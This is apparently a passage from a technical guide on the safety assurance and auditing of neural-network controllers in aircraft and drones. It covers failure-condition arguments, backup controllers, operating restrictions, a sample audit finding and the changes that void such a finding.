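In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) apply the properties to a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft towards the centre of the runway after touchdown. They assume the system belongs to design assurance level A, the level for failures with catastrophic consequences. Although the FAA sponsored the study, the paper does not state FAA policy.

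The design has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each feeds a separate subsystem made up of an input filter and a trained network. The filter blocks images unlike the training data. The network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and the angle between the two. A flight management system compares the three sets of estimates and sends commands to the autopilot.

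The network is small, with layers of 128, 16, 8 and 8 neurons and two outputs. Its developers trained it on about 179,000 simulated images. All of the images came from a camera on the right wing, although the proposed design also uses cameras in two other positions. The network's squared error was 15.7 on night images and 2.7 to 3.7 in the other lighting conditions.

Because engineers can't always trace the parts of a network to requirements, Paul and colleagues treat the network and its filter as one component when they argue for innocuity. In outline, their argument runs:

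1. Engineers identify every failure condition of the component. This includes an ordinary wrong answer if it could contribute to an unacceptable impact.
2. For each failure condition, engineers write a requirement that mitigates it, either for the component or for the equipment that receives its outputs.
3. Any part with an unacceptable impact would cause one of these failure conditions, which the requirements already mitigate. So no part can have such an impact.

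For example, one failure condition is that slightly distorted images lead to wrong estimates. To mitigate this, the training data must include all known variations that could affect the output, except deliberate attacks. A wrong estimate on an ordinary image is harder to deal with because the component cannot recognise it. The flight management system must therefore announce a failure if all three sets of estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row.

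The argument can cover a mechanism that nobody has found, because it starts from the component's outputs. Whatever happens inside the network, its estimates can only be right, wrong or missing. But the first step requires a complete list of failure conditions, and Paul and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove a list is complete in real environments.

Comparing the estimates can also miss an error. If all three subsystems run the same network, one trigger on the runway could make them wrong in the same way, and they would still agree. Paul and colleagues offer the three-way design only as a simple illustration. They set out what engineers would have to show but give no evidence that a real system meets those conditions.

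They make several further assumptions:

- Supervised learning, in which the training data include the right answers, produced the network before deployment.
- The network receives images prepared in exactly the same way during training, testing and flight.
- The developers keep the data for the final checks separate from the data they used to build the network.
- Engineers verify the surrounding equipment separately.

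The drone's network learned by reinforcement, so the argument doesn't yet cover it, though Paul and colleagues think the argument could be adapted. The network also commands the motors directly, so the developers would have to add something downstream to catch its errors.

### Rules for machine learning in aircraft

In July 2026, Paul and colleagues wrote that the FAA and NASA were still considering the properties as a possible basis for approving software that existing standards can't cover. Their plan applies the properties to the network, and either existing standards or the properties to everything else. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024) proposes a similar split for controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

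EASA has its own objectives for "learning assurance", meaning evidence about how developers trained and checked a network. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint group to write ARP6983/ED-324, a standard for machine learning in aircraft. An auditor who relies on any of these documents should record the edition and whether it was a draft or in force on the day of signing.

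### Choosing what to do with the unit

The developers can retrain the network under constraints, which is most promising when the auditor has some idea why the unit is necessary. If the unit seems to be correcting another unit's error, dropout or a penalty on large weights may prevent that. A smaller network would also leave fewer units to explain, and Eschmann and colleagues flew real drones with only 16 hidden units. But the retrained network needs a new audit and may also have unexplained units.

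Replacing the network with a conventional autopilot avoids the problem, since engineers can say what each part of the autopilot is for. The owner should first test both in the same simulated conditions. If the autopilot fails in 0.12% of flights and the network in 0.1%, replacing the network would mean two extra failures in every 10,000 flights, which many owners would accept. Replacement is less attractive if the network can do something that no hand-designed controller can.

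A third possibility is to keep the network and contain it with a simple, verified backup, as in Cofer's collision-avoidance system. Nobody has to explain unit 37 for this to work, but the drone must be high enough to survive the worst command the network could give during the handover. Suppose the drone is descending at speed v, the handover takes t seconds, and the network cuts the motors during that time. If the backup can then slow the descent at a rate a, and g is the acceleration of gravity, the drone needs a height of at least

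$$h=vt+\tfrac12 gt^2+\frac{(v+gt)^2}{2a}$$

With a descent of 3 metres per second, a handover of 0.1 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the formula gives 1.9 metres. An engineer who assumed constant speed during the handover would get 1.2 metres, which is too little to stop the drone before it hits the ground. The formula holds only if the drone stays upright, so a real design needs a larger margin.

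*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes another kind of backup, for a collision-avoidance network that imitates a table of correct advice. The network's developers compare its output with every point in the table and store the right answer wherever the network is wrong. The combined system is then provably correct at all those points. The drone has no such table, so this method won't work for it.

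Restricting the operating conditions usually takes the least work and can make a backup more effective. For example, limiting the descent to 1 metre per second reduces the height needed in the calculation above to about 0.5 metres. But the operator must be able to enforce the restriction. They can set a wind limit, but they can't rule out false position readings, because an attacker could cause one.

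Finally, the owner can accept the unit as it is. This is reasonable if the worst outcome is tolerable, as with a 32-gram drone in a netted hall. Accepting it is much harder to justify for a 2.4-kilogram drone above a crowd, where a backup combined with restrictions is probably the best choice. The owner should sign the acceptance, because the auditor's job is only to describe the risk.

### A model finding

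The drone is imaginary, so the figures below are too, but they show how specific an entry should be.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System version | Controller 4.2, identified by digital fingerprints of the weight file, the surrounding code and the compiled program |
| Boundary | Includes the network, the code that scales readings and limits commands, and the flight computer. Excludes the sensors, motors and airframe |
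| Match with the test copy | On one million recorded readings, the copy's commands differed from the flight computer's by at most 0.001 |
| Conditions | Wind up to 8 m/s; height 3 to 50 m; readings at most 20 milliseconds late; successive position readings at most 10 m apart; descent at most 1 m/s |
| Behaviour and tolerance | The intact drone fails in 0.1% of ten-second simulated flights. A unit is necessary if its loss adds more than 0.1 percentage points |
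| Parts examined | All 100 hidden units, one at a time, each held at its average for 56,000 flights; also 60 pairs that seemed to compensate for each other. No larger groups or single connections |
| Necessary units | 39 necessary; 2 undecided and treated as necessary; 59 not necessary when knocked out alone |
| Unexplained remainder | Units 12, 37 and 58. None can shift a motor command by more than 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1 |
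| Effect of the remainder | With formulas in place of the 38 explained units and the 59 others held at their averages, the drone fails in 0.12% of flights. With the three unexplained units also held at their averages, it fails in 2.3% |
| Search for unwanted behaviour | No uncommanded dive in 56,000 intact flights, which supports a limit of about one in 18,700 simulated flights with 95% confidence. Two verifiers proved that the network never commands a steep descent within the stated range of readings |
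| Decision | The owner accepts the three units on condition that the verified backup is active, and will review the decision in 12 months |

The finding should report the effect of the unexplained units alongside the count of explained ones. An explanation that covers 38 of 41 necessary units sounds nearly complete even when the failure rate rises from 0.12% to 2.3% without the other three.

The finding should also state which claims the auditor is not making:

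- The auditor does not claim that the network contains no unwanted mechanism.
- The auditor does not claim that the 59 other units are harmless outside the stated conditions. Five of them never changed their output during the tests.
- The auditor does not claim that the drone is safe if somebody feeds it readings outside the proven range.
- The auditor does not claim that the simulated failure rate holds in real flight. The drone made 300 real flights without a failure, which supports a limit of only 1%.

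### Changes that void the finding

The finding applies to one version of the controller in one set of conditions. Holloway requires developers to keep all the evidence under change control, so that any change to the product or its records leaves a trace. Paul and colleagues would check a network after training, pruning and optimisation, and again on the computer that will run it. They also note that a network's inputs may stop resembling its training data, for example because sensors are new or recalibrated or the processor has changed.

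| Change | What it can affect | What the auditor must repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, however brief | Every weight | The whole audit |
| Compression, such as pruning or rounding the weights | The balance between units that correct each other | The comparison of commands, the knock-outs, the explanations, the trigger search and the proofs |
| New chip or compiler | Rounding, the order of calculations and timing | The comparison of commands, the timing tests, the proofs' allowance for rounding and the handover to the backup |
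| New sensor, calibration or image and signal processing | Noise, delay and the range of readings | The operating conditions, the flights, the knock-outs and the trigger search |
| New airframe or load | How the drone responds to commands | The flights, the knock-outs and the backup calculation |

Compression changes each weight only slightly, but these changes can add up. If the developers store weights between −1 and 1 in 8 bits, rounding changes each one by at most about 0.004, but a unit that adds up 100 inputs of size 1 could receive a total that is wrong by 0.39. Most of the error will usually cancel, but the auditor has to measure whether it does.

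A new chip matters even more for a circuit that depends on the physics of its hardware. Thompson's tone circuit lost about 7% of its fitness when he moved it to another part of the same chip, so a finding for such a circuit should name the individual chip and the region the circuit uses. For the drone, the operator can compare the digital fingerprints before each flight. If they don't match, the drone should stay on the ground until the auditor finds out what changed.
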